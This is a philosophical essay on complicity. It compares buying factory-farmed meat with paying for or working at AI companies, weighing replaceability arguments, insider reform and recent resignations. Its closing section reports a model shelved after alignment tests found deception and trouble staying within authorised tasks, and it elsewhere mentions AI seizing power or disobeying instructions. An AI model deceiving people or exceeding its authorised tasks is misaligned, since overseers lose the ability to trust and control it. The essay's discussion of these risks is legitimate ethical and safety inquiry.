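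Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, objects that simple appeals to complicity would make too many purchases wrong. Oil companies do serious wrongs, and their fuel powers the lorries that deliver nearly everything in the shops, so even buying a tin of sweetcorn would make someone complicit. He suggests asking how essential the harm is to the product. Sweetcorn can be grown without abusing anyone, but making a steak requires killing a cow. Budolfson thinks many vegetarians eat eggs, even though caged hens suffer more than most beef cattle, because they believe hens can lay eggs without suffering.

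Discarded meat is a useful test of these accounts. A man takes home a factory-farmed steak from the bin behind a supermarket. Singer has no objection, since eating it harms no animal. Martin's account seems to allow this too, because taking food from a bin doesn't signal demand. Essentiality handles the case less well. The steak in the bin has the same history as the one on the shelf, so the harm is equally essential to both, but Budolfson himself treats the steak from the bin as far less objectionable than one that causes suffering.

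Martin's account is awkward too, because it can put a lot of moral weight on a small payment. Suppose the supermarket cuts the steak's price to fifty cents just before throwing it away. The man joins the group that signals demand if he pays, but not if he waits an hour and takes the steak from the bin.

Some people would refuse to eat a steak thrown in a bin for reasons that have little to do with complicity. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* describes the philosopher Cora Diamond's argument that a vegetarian who objects to killing animals need not object to eating a sheep that died in an accident, whereas nobody sees a human accident victim as food. Someone who saw cows as we see people would refuse the steak wherever it came from.

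Schwarz (2025) suggests in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism* that replies to the inefficacy objection may be better at showing that being vegan is morally good than that it is obligatory. This seems right about the accounts that don't rely on the effects of a purchase. Martin gives the man a reason to stay out of the group, but it is unclear how strong that reason is if his joining harms no chicken.

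### Two thousand dollars a death

In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, priced contributions to the industry in much the way that Singer prices chickens. The argument had begun over a contest for fiction written with AI. The commenter assumed a 1 in 8 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, which makes one billion expected deaths, and put total investment in AI at just under $2 trillion:

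$2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 deaths = $2,000 per death

Contributing $2,000 to AI development would therefore be about as bad as killing a stranger.

The arithmetic is correct, and the result is still uncomfortable with a different probability. Hubinger's 10 per cent gives $2,500 per death, and a probability ten times lower gives $25,000. The $2 trillion investment figure is more doubtful. If the danger comes from future systems, the total should include all spending on AI until those systems exist. If that total is $10 trillion, the figure is $10,000 per death. The commenter thought that using current investment was conservative because a dollar now does more than a dollar later. The calculation also leaves out every benefit of AI, although the commenter described the result as a *net* loss. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases if it doesn't kill us would have to subtract a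 great deal from that loss.

Paying a company $2,000 contributes less than $2,000 to development, because much of the money goes on running the chatbot. The commenter's opponent in the discussion guessed that a few thousand dollars of AI use would leave the companies a few hundred, or about a tenth, to spend on training a bigger model. The teacher's subscription costs $240 a year. If $24 of that goes to development, she causes 0.012 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 83 chance of killing somebody, which is far too high a risk to justify for help with lesson plans.

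The opponent then argued that the money mostly replaces other funding. A company that gets more from one investor will choose to raise less from the rest, so it ends up with slightly more money and slightly better terms, and spends less time fundraising. Brendan Long makes the same argument about subscriptions in *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, another LessWrong discussion. He says that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars it would sell more shares, so his $20 a month only means that existing shareholders give up a slightly smaller part of the company. If nine-tenths of the teacher's $24 replaces other funding, her yearly contribution falls to 0.0012 expected deaths, or 1 in 830.

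The commenter replied that investment attracts more investment, and that investors take sales as a sign that a company will grow. If so, a dollar from a customer could bring in more than a dollar. Similarly, one person's purchase of chicken affects what others buy, but economists have estimated the size of that effect. Neither side on LessWrong had an estimate for AI, so it isn't clear whether the 1 in 83 figure is too high or too low.

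Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, goes further than Long and argues that paying for a subscription gives the industry no power. Bowman says that investors and lenders keep the companies going, that most subscriptions appear to lose money, and that the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on Earth boycotted it. It is hard to believe that its power would survive such a boycott for long. Investors fund these companies because they expect people to pay for the products eventually, and they might soon lose patience with a chatbot that nobody used. Bowman, who thinks the industry does harm in other ways, still largely refuses to pay.

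The opponent's other reply was that risk doesn't rise in proportion to money. The calculation divides total harm by total spending, which gives the harm of an average dollar. Budolfson calls it a fallacy to assume that a particular act has the average effect of acts of its kind. But if the risk rises in jumps and the teacher has no idea where they are, then by the reasoning that Isaacs and colleagues apply to chickens, her expected effect moves back towards the average. She needs a reason to think that *her* dollars add less risk than most. One possible reason is that the companies already have nearly all the money they can usefully spend, so the latest trillion adds much less danger than the first.

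Even then, the comparison with chickens is weaker than it looks. Economists can observe how chicken production responds to demand, but nobody can observe how the chance of extinction changes when AI companies receive more money. Inferring an effect per dollar from a large overall effect is therefore a matter of judgement.

The commenter eventually defended a more modest rule. If all you know about an act is that it belongs to a kind that does harm overall, you should presume that it does harm. The opponent agreed, but thought the rule very weak, because we usually know more than that and because the answer depends on how we group acts. The teacher's subscription, for example, can be grouped with payments to AI companies or with things that help children understand fractions.

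### Free use, paid use and safety work

Free users are still worth something to the company, even though they pay nothing and use some of its computing power. The teacher's use of the free version therefore probably still helps the company, though less than paying would.

Using an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, is the closest equivalent to eating a steak from the bin. Long would consider using one to avoid funding more capable systems. But unlike the steak, an open model doesn't go to waste if nobody takes it, and its maker can cite the number of downloads when seeking investors. The comparison fits best when someone quietly uses an old model.

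Larger payments matter more. Long would reconsider if the spending were enough to matter to OpenAI, if the use led other people to use ChatGPT, or if a boycott were large enough for the company to notice. A school that buys accounts for sixty teachers contributes sixty times as much as a teacher who buys one, and the head who signs the contract decides for all of them.

Cancelling a subscription doesn't end a person's involvement either, since her bank and phone company may be paying for AI with her money. The philosopher Ted Warfield raised the same problem about meat, noting that some of what we pay the phone company ends up buying its employees' chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that a $100 phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs, so spending the $100 on chicken supports the industry thousands of times more. The gap is probably narrower for AI, because a phone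 company may buy AI for its own business, but the direct payment is still the main concern.

Suppose a researcher spends $2,000 on Claude to find out whether it deceives its users. On the LessWrong figures, that is one-billionth of all the investment in AI, so she is responsible for one-billionth of the risk. Her research offsets this if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. Anyone who counts tiny increases in risk against the teacher must also count tiny reductions in the researcher's favour. The researcher also has an excuse that the teacher lacks, because she can't test Claude without using it, whereas the teacher can plan lessons without a chatbot.

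The excuse depends on the research doing some good. Some people who fear AI think published safety research has made matters slightly worse by helping companies build more capable systems. The excuse is also easy to stretch. The commenter's opponent defended buying shares in funds that include AI companies partly on the grounds that the returns would pay for more time on safety research. The teacher could likewise say that her chatbot saves her an hour a week, which she might spend writing to politicians about AI, but that counts for something only if she does write to them.

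Many users would consider all this irrelevant. Thomas Kwa, answering the same question as Long, called using chatbots a "no-brainer" and said that they made Kwa several per cent more productive and that a boycott was nowhere near the best way to help the world. Another participant, Alexei, had given them up and found the productivity argument laughable given the possible consequences. Alexei agreed that one subscriber makes little difference, but said that a consumer has no other leverage. The two disagree more about whether convenience can justify a small contribution to a possible catastrophe than about how much money reaches OpenAI.

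### The killer's restaurant

Kwa, Alexei and Long were answering someone who compared using chatbots to eating at a restaurant run by the person who killed your family. The killer got away with it and the restaurant is the best in town, but you wouldn't eat there, even though your dinner would do no further harm.

Kwa objected that OpenAI had built ChatGPT recklessly, not maliciously. The objection is weak because, as someone replied, most people would also avoid a restaurant owned by a man who had killed their family through recklessness.

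A bigger difference is that the restaurant owner has already killed people, and they were your people. You stay away out of loyalty to them, and a stranger who knows the story has a weaker reason to do so. If the charge against AI companies is that they may kill everyone, there are no victims yet to be loyal to. A closer comparison is a restaurant owner who keeps dynamite under a crowded street and spends his profits on more of it. The obvious reason to eat elsewhere is that your dinner helps pay for the dynamite, and the strength of that reason depends on how much dynamite one dinner buys.

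The original restaurant example fits the charge of theft better. If a company trained its chatbot on a novelist's books without asking or paying her, she can refuse to use the chatbot without working out where her $20 would go, just as you can refuse the killer's food. Her friends may refuse for her sake, but the teacher, who has never met her, has less reason to.

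## Working for the producer

George has a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work to support them. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse, but the older man points out that refusing won't close the laboratory. The post will go to a rival who has no scruples about the work and will probably pursue it with more zeal.

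The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job, and that this showed something was missing from utilitarianism. But many people who aren't utilitarians find the older chemist's argument persuasive, and employees of AI companies often make much the same argument about their own jobs.

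### The replaceability argument

The older chemist is relying on George's *replaceability*, the fact that someone else will do the job if George does not. Written out, his argument has three premises:

1. If George refuses the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in it as George would.
3. The harm a job does is a reason to refuse it only if taking it leads to more harm than refusing.

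If all of this is true, the weapons give George no reason to refuse the job. The claims about the rival are guesses about the labour market. Williams rejected the moral claim about reasons.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used similar reasoning to defend taking a lucrative job, perhaps a morally controversial one, and giving much of the pay to charity. A charity that fails to recruit you will usually find someone nearly as good. But a banker who gives away half her salary takes the place of someone who would have done the same harm at the bank and probably kept the money. MacAskill held that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that it is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career.

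He and Benjamin Todd had founded 80,000 Hours, a group that gives careers advice to people who want to do good. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the group admitted that it had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and that people were treating it as a stronger consideration than it was. The group thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

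### Where the rival goes

A worked example shows what the older chemist left out. Suppose George would add 40 days of progress to weapons research in a year, and his rival would add 60. If we compare only these two, George's taking the job changes the total by 40 − 60 = −20 days, so he slows the research.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the "Simple Analysis" and criticises it for ignoring what the rival does next. Suppose the rival gets a job at another weapons laboratory, displacing a third chemist who would have added 30 days of progress there and who now goes to work for a paint company. The two laboratories make 60 + 30 = 90 days of progress without George and 40 + 60 = 100 with him, so he speeds up the research by 10 days even though he is less keen than his rival.

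The number of posts can change too. When more chemists are willing to make weapons, laboratories can recruit more easily and cheaply, so they may recruit more. If there is a one in four chance that the other laboratory hires both the rival and the third chemist, that adds another 7.5 days on average:

George's effect = (40 − 30) + (0.25 × 30) = 17.5 days

The first bracket is the gap between George and the person who ends up outside the field, and the second is the effect on total hiring. The result is less than half of the 40 days George would see himself adding, so replaceability matters. But he would still speed up the research, and the older chemist was right only if the rival would have ended up somewhere harmless without the job.

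*Replaceability* (Christiano 2013) also considers effects on other parts of the economy. The paint company has gained a chemist, and whoever would have employed George has lost one. If George would have worked for a firm developing antibiotics, some patients are worse off as well.

### Integrity and rights

Williams's objection would stand even if George did slow the research down. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what *we* do, rather than for what we fail to prevent other people from doing. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian asks him to drop that commitment because, given a rival's plans, dropping it would have better results, and counts his distress as one more small harm. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because it treats his commitments as if they had no special connection to what he does.

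Refusing for this reason can look self-indulgent. If the rival's zeal leads to a weapon that kills people in a village, their relatives might think George protected his conscience at the villagers' expense. This objection is strong when refusing clearly makes things worse, but the older chemist's word is weak evidence that it does. In the worked example, George faces no conflict, because refusing is better for the villagers too.

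The objection from rights concerns the victims' claims against George. If the job included testing gas on prisoners, the rival would have tested it on the same prisoners, but that wouldn't give George their permission, and each of them could still complain that George gassed him. Gardner similarly argues that an arms dealer has to justify his own sales even if another dealer would have made them.

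How far this applies depends on what the worker does. It applies directly to a slaughterhouse worker if chickens have a right not to be killed. If only their suffering matters, then it matters again who would replace him, since a careful worker who checks that each bird is unconscious may be better for the birds than his replacement. A researcher who makes an AI model more capable kills nobody, though she might still violate people's rights by exposing them to a serious risk without their consent. But executives decide whether to train and release the model, so she at most helps impose that risk.

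### Pay for immoral work

*Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, by Schneider, Brun and Weber, examines whether people behave like George when they choose jobs, using surveys, administrative wage records and laboratory experiments. In the records, jobs that people see as immoral pay more. The higher pay might instead reflect rarer skills or other unpleasant features of the jobs, so the economists also ran an experiment, which showed that the immorality of the work itself raised the pay.

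They also measured how averse people were to acting immorally. Less averse people were more likely to end up doing immoral work in the laboratory, and were less put off by firms and industries with a bad reputation. In a 2020 summary of the project, Brun, Schneider and Weber worried that this sorting might be bad for society, because it puts the least scrupulous people in the jobs where they can do the most harm.

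The older chemist could cite this to support his prediction about the rival, but the wage premium counts against him. If producers have to pay extra because many people refuse to work for them, each refusal makes labour slightly more expensive, and they will probably hire somewhat fewer people in total, which he ignored.

Schneider and colleagues also found that people who avoided immoral work seemed to do so mainly to avoid being involved in it, rather than to prevent its consequences. Most people seem to think about such jobs more like Williams than like MacAskill. This suggests that telling people they are replaceable won't remove much of their reluctance. It doesn't show that Williams was right, since people may care more about feeling morally clean than about the victims.

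### Scarce talent

The argument from replaceability is weakest for people employers can't easily replace. Suppose a gifted AI researcher adds 100 days of progress a year, the person she might keep out of the field would add 60, and there is an even chance that the companies would find room for both. Her expected effect is (100 − 60) + (0.5 × 60) = 70 days, or 70 per cent of the work she does. If the companies would hire every researcher that good they could find, she displaces nobody, and her effect is the full 100 days.

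Frontier AI companies compete hard for such people. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers have been leading a revolt inside OpenAI and Anthropic and reshaping both companies. This suggests they are hard to replace, since managers would have little reason to give way to people they could replace in a week. A researcher who accepts several million dollars because hardly anyone else can do her job also can't easily excuse herself by saying that someone else would do it if she didn't.

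A better reply for her is that the companies may be bidding for a small advantage over each other, since a few months' lead can be worth billions. If she leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, Anthropic loses a great deal, but the industry may move just as fast. Her salary shows how much she matters to her employer, but it is a poor guide to how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of her.

### The slaughterhouse and the laboratory

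It is natural to judge a slaughterhouse worker less harshly than an AI researcher. The slaughterhouse worker may live in a town with one large employer, or be a recent immigrant with few other offers. The researcher could work for a university, a bank or one of the many software companies that don't train frontier models, and even the worst of these jobs would probably pay more than the best one open to the slaughterhouse worker.

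Pay matters in two ways. Someone who needs this month's wages for the rent has an excuse that a person with years of savings lacks. And a researcher who holds company stock gains when the company grows, while a slaughterhouse worker on an hourly wage gains almost nothing. This is consistent with the wage premium that Schneider and colleagues found, because that premium is a tendency across many jobs, and slaughterhouses often recruit people who have little power to demand extra pay for unpleasant work.

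They also differ in skill. If a slaughterhouse can train a worker's replacement in a few days, the worker makes little difference to how many animals it kills, though it may have to run more slowly without him if it can't find enough willing people. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, he is less responsible because he has few options, and he contributes less because his skills are ordinary.

The comparison is less one-sided when it comes to what each of them knows. A man who hangs live chickens on a moving line handles thousands in a shift and knows that they die. But he may have no reason to think the killing is wrong, since his neighbours, his church and the government all treat it as normal. The researcher may be contributing to a catastrophe that never happens, but she has probably heard colleagues call her work dangerous. Hubinger's warning came from inside Anthropic, and Nolan quotes his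 colleague Samuel Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These points affect how blameworthy the two are, but they don't make the slaughterhouse worker's act less wrong. If killing animals is wrong, he is a principal because he kills them himself, while she is only an accomplice.

### The tobacco comparison

In 2025 people argued online about whether working at an AI company shows worse character than working at a tobacco company. Drake, who works at Anthropic on making models more capable, thought the AI job shows better character, even though AI could have much worse effects. Drake thought most employees of AI labs fall somewhere between unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. They don't think their work does the harm that critics claim. Drake preferred to blame people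 for particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or misstating their beliefs to win favour.

One critic replied that ignorance doesn't always remove responsibility. If you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you owe its victims some help even though you never meant to rob them. This is true, but owing help is different from having a bad character, as Aquinas suggested in his treatment of restitution. Drake still conceded that one could reasonably accuse many people at AI labs of negligence or wilful ignorance, which might be their main moral failing.

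Another critic accused Drake of special pleading, because tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. The critic thought tobacco workers look worse only because society has spent decades stigmatising their industry. The critic also argued that people in AI can't claim they weren't warned, because most have met the arguments and their own chief executives have acknowledged the danger.

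The critic compares deaths that happen every year with deaths that may never happen. At Hubinger's 10 per cent probability, the expected toll still equals a hundred years of tobacco deaths. But these are totals for whole industries, so we can't infer from them how much one employee contributes, let alone what that employee's character is.

Drake accepted that someone who shared the critic's beliefs and took a typical job at an AI lab *would* show worse character than a tobacco worker. Drake thought that failing to engage with the arguments was a character flaw, but one that most people would have by default. A third participant objected that most people don't fail in this way, because they take jobs with far less influence over others. Anyone clever and determined enough to gain power has a duty to use it well.

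That seems right about responsibility. The same carelessness is worse in a lorry driver than in a cyclist, and the lorry driver ought to know it. But this doesn't show that the people in control have unusually bad characters, and on that narrower point Drake has the better argument.

But Drake's defence covers fewer people than it seems to. It excuses those who have thought about their work and sincerely believe it is safe or beneficial, but it does little for a researcher who expects a catastrophe and stays for the salary. Drake's own job had a different justification, that it reduces existential risk overall, though Drake put the chance that it was instead a horrible mistake and immensely harmful at about 25 per cent. Whether someone may take that risk depends on how much good the work does if it isn't a mistake, and sincerity doesn't settle the question.

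### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He still thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

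*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon denied his warning was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock would have vested, which supports his denial. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. If the danger lies in future models, a pretraining researcher can withhold his help only before a company builds the dangerous one. That is a reply to the objection that he left over wrongdoing that hasn't happened.

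Coxon addressed the replaceability argument directly. Nolan quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Anthropic can presumably find someone else to do his pretraining work, but he is harder to replace as a critic. His post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. No one knows what those readers will do, but an estimate of what Coxon changed by leaving has to include any effect on them as well as the difference between him and the next hire.

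That October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) summarises them in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Coxon recalled that at first the work felt like any other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. Later he grew frightened of the models his colleagues were about to train. A conversation about Anthropic's plans for the next year convinced him to leave, and his first thought was that he didn't want to take part. He had no idea what he would do after resigning and telling people why. Like George, he decided not to take part before he knew whether refusing would help.

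Some of the others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described how much a researcher gives up besides money. Another researcher had told him that he was nobody now, and asked who would protect him. OpenAI had also said he could keep his vested equity only if he promised not to disparage the company. He refused to sign, but eventually kept the equity. Losing colleagues, status and inside information is hard, and may explain why decent people stay, but it is much easier to bear than losing the income that pays the rent.

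Researchers still have to supply the models with ideas and supervise them closely, but Coxon expected a later generation of models to have ideas just as good as theirs. If he is right, a company might replace a gifted researcher who quits with a model and lose little. Researchers who want to use their scarcity to slow AI development would then have to do it soon.

### Jobs within one company

Coxon's job was close to the source of the danger, since he feared larger and better-trained models. Nearly every factor counts heavily against a pretraining researcher who thinks as he does, although she probably doesn't share any *wrongful* aim, because wanting to build superintelligence is different from wanting it to kill people. There are rare exceptions. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview introduced by Qureshi, recalled a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than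 human beings do, though she didn't think the view was common in the labs. If such a man helped to build an AI that replaced us, he would be close to a formal cooperator in our extinction.

Safety researchers want to reduce the danger, but their work can also help a company to release its models. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and, according to 不懂经, was responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as the leader of the safety team's transparency work. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants. He made the public a little safer if OpenAI would have released the twelve models anyway with worse reports. But if it would have held one back until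 somebody could write a decent report, he helped the company release that model. Both could be true of different releases, so we can't tell from a safety job title whether someone's work reduces the danger.

A receptionist's job at the same company is much easier to defend. Her replacement would answer the telephone just as well, she has no say in what the company trains, and she could do the same work for a dentist. On Kutz's theory she still knowingly plays a part in what the company does, but few people would think she needs much of an excuse.

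Other support jobs matter far more. A recruiter who persuades ten gifted researchers to join may speed up the work more than any one of them, because she directly affects how many people are hired. A security guard who prevents the theft of a dangerous model may reduce the risk. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped Google DeepMind by helping to shape its public messaging. He quit in late 2025 to campaign for restraining the industry, and told TIME that he had "only told half the story".

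Belief in the company's mission also doesn't always depend on a person's role. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who called themselves "ants" and would readily move to duller, lower-status work if that would help the mission. An office manager who joined for the mission may share the company's purpose more fully than a pretraining researcher who likes the mathematics. Where staff move easily between teams, someone who accepts a job in safety should ask what she would do if the company wanted her in pretraining next year.

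## Joining a harmful company in order to reform it

Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company usually claims more for it than the older chemist claimed for George's. He said that the weapons research would go on without George. She says that the industry will do less harm because she has joined it. Her argument has five premises:

1. The industry will exist whether or not people like her join it.
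2. Careful people inside it do less harm than the people they displace.
3. Some research that would reduce the harm requires access to the largest systems, which the companies own.
4. Insiders gain influence over their company, its rivals and the government.
5. If the plan fails, the careful people will leave.

Founders can use the argument too. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) recalls that Anthropic began in 2021 with researchers who had left OpenAI after a bitter dispute and said they wanted to put safety first. Ellen complains that the company has since moved from cautious demonstrations to selling models to Amazon and the military.

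### Vegans with a poultry business

*A Modest Proposal: Why Vegans Should Start Factory Farms*, a satire on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to chicken farming. Its narrator, the vegan founder of a company called Aligned Agriculture, argues that factory farming will happen anyway, so it is better if the people running the farms are troubled by it. The narrator also claims that serious welfare researchers need a shed with half a million hens, because they can't study industrial suffering by watching ten chickens in a university pen. Owning large farms is also supposed to get the vegans onto government advisory committees, which protesting would not do. The vegans promise to close the business as soon as their research shows that factory farming is irredeemably harmful, but say they "simply haven't reached that conclusion yet".

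Much of this satire is aimed at Anthropic. The vegans' Responsible Farming Policy, now in its twelfth version, parodies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for developing more capable models. The vegans choose their own limits on suffering, check their own compliance, and "thoughtfully update" any commitment they can't keep. Their chief executive runs the commercial side and also oversees the team that warns of conflicts between welfare and profit. When a critic asks what would change their minds, they promise to answer just after they sell shares to the public.

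The satire depends on readers finding the plan absurd for chickens and then noticing that the argument about AI has the same form. Several commenters liked the plan instead. One said it didn't seem clearly wrong and might have made sense in 2010. Another called it probably the most impactful idea on the forum that year, and suggested that people who care about animals could sit on the boards of meat companies and press for small changes on economic grounds. One farm could sell meat from animals that had suffered half as much, and a big producer could pay for research into artificial protein. A third commenter wondered whether the satire had attracted more people to reforming factory farms from inside than it had deterred from joining AI companies.

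### How much a careful farm has to displace

Suppose the vegans raise a million chickens a year, each of which suffers 20 per cent less than a chicken on an ordinary farm. If an ordinary chicken's suffering counts as one unit, the new farm adds 800,000 units. It also puts a million more chickens on the market, which lowers the price slightly and leads other farmers to raise fewer. The vegans reduce total suffering only if the other farmers cut back by more than 800,000 birds.

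The estimate that Isaacs and colleagues cite for buyers gives a rough answer. If farmers raise 0.76 fewer chickens for each one that people stop buying, the same simple model of the market implies that they also raise about 0.76 fewer for each one that a newcomer adds, because in both cases they are responding to a lower price. The vegans therefore displace 760,000 birds and make things slightly worse:

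(1,000,000 × 0.8) − (1,000,000 × 0.76) = 40,000 extra units of suffering

If their chickens suffered half as much as ordinary ones, as the commenter from Brussels imagined, total suffering would fall by 260,000 units. A farm can treat its birds better than its rivals do and still increase total chicken suffering, so premise 2 holds only if the careful people are *much* more careful, or displace nearly as much as they add.

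Watts, who doubted that Anthropic was any safer per dollar than its rivals, also suggested in the comments on *A Modest Proposal* that the company might add more to the industry than it takes from those rivals, since it attracts investment and creates demand for chatbots. Nobody has an equivalent of the 0.76 figure for AI companies. The figure could even be negative, because a rival that loses customers to Anthropic may speed up work on its next model.

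Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks its competitors would not slow down if it withdrew. In his view, too many of them don't believe in the risks, and they would welcome the news because it would improve their chances of winning and help them recruit. This supports premise 1, but his claim is about what would happen if Anthropic stopped now. It is weaker evidence about whether the industry would have moved as fast if Anthropic had never started.

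### Carlsmith's reasons

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about the risk that AI would seize power. He left in autumn 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

In much of the essay, Carlsmith makes arguments that an opponent of the company might make. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits did not currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build it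 was that someone else might do so instead.

He nevertheless judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier company is well placed to study the most capable models and publish the results, to show the public how they misbehave, and to support regulation, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, although he added that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He was wary of relying on the company to do the right thing if that would cripple its business.

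His decision didn't depend on that judgement. He wrote that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he thought some people he knew were right to do safety work at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. This makes an employee's choice easier to justify than a founder's, because a safety researcher only has to show that the company is better with her in it, not that it should exist.

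Carlsmith also considered the objection to his own job that better instructions may not help much, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey them. He gave this some weight, but replied that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying, as King Midas suffered from getting what he asked for. The instructions might also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

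He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to resign or to see the company's shares lose value. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader thought it important that he hold no shares. Another pointed out that a warning may be more credible from someone who stands to lose money by giving it.

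Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, replied "Sellout" on X and called the essay "grade A cope". She was accusing him of wanting the job and finding the reasons afterwards. Outsiders can't check this, and it bears more on how blameworthy he is than on whether he should have joined, because his pay doesn't determine whether his work makes Claude safer.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more useful objection, that the essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and ignored the option of campaigning, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat, for a treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith had answered part of this. He supported such restraint, but thought that a pause would mainly buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that companies can help bring a pause about by sharing evidence of danger. But he declined to explain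 how he had compared the job with his other options, and that comparison may well decide whether someone who already has readers on AI risk should take such a job.

### Research inside the companies

Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so premise 3 has some merit. But researchers don't have to work for an AI company to have access to its models. One commenter on the satire noted that scientists carry out welfare studies on real farms, but that farmers don't usually run these studies themselves, and people probably wouldn't trust the results if they did. AI companies could let outside scientists study their models on similar terms.

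In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) went further and argued that safety research inside the companies makes matters worse. Methods for making a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, and a researcher who discovers a dangerous ability may give others the idea to build it. Ellen also doubted that safety methods could ever catch up with engineers who keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more things. Managers can move safety researchers to other work, and those who refuse lose their jobs. The company can also use its safety team to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

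The point about recruitment has some support. After Jan Leike left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety might become more important in competing for talent. That gives companies a commercial reason to be careful, which is what reformers want. But a careful company may also attract gifted engineers who then make its models more capable.

80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen and said that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter in the same discussion defended the reformers on grounds of replaceability. If they turned the job down, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the company would still have a safety team to show off. The commenter thought that jobs making models more capable were probably worth taking too, because an engineer who talks about extinction is harder to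 dismiss than a safety specialist who does.

Ellen said in a reply that it could be limiting to treat the decision as one person's alone. She argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community would learn that they now considered the work harmful. This seems right about the groups, because an organisation that steers many careers can change how many people want to work for the companies, as well as who fills one post. The argument is less help to a single applicant, who may turn down a job without anyone hearing about it.

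### What insiders have changed

OpenAI's decisions in late 2026 provide evidence for and against premise 4. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withdrawing a valuable product was a clear success for safety staff. But the model's reported faults, deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, would also have annoyed customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode shows that safety tests can briefly delay a release when the faults they find are also bad for business.

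On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

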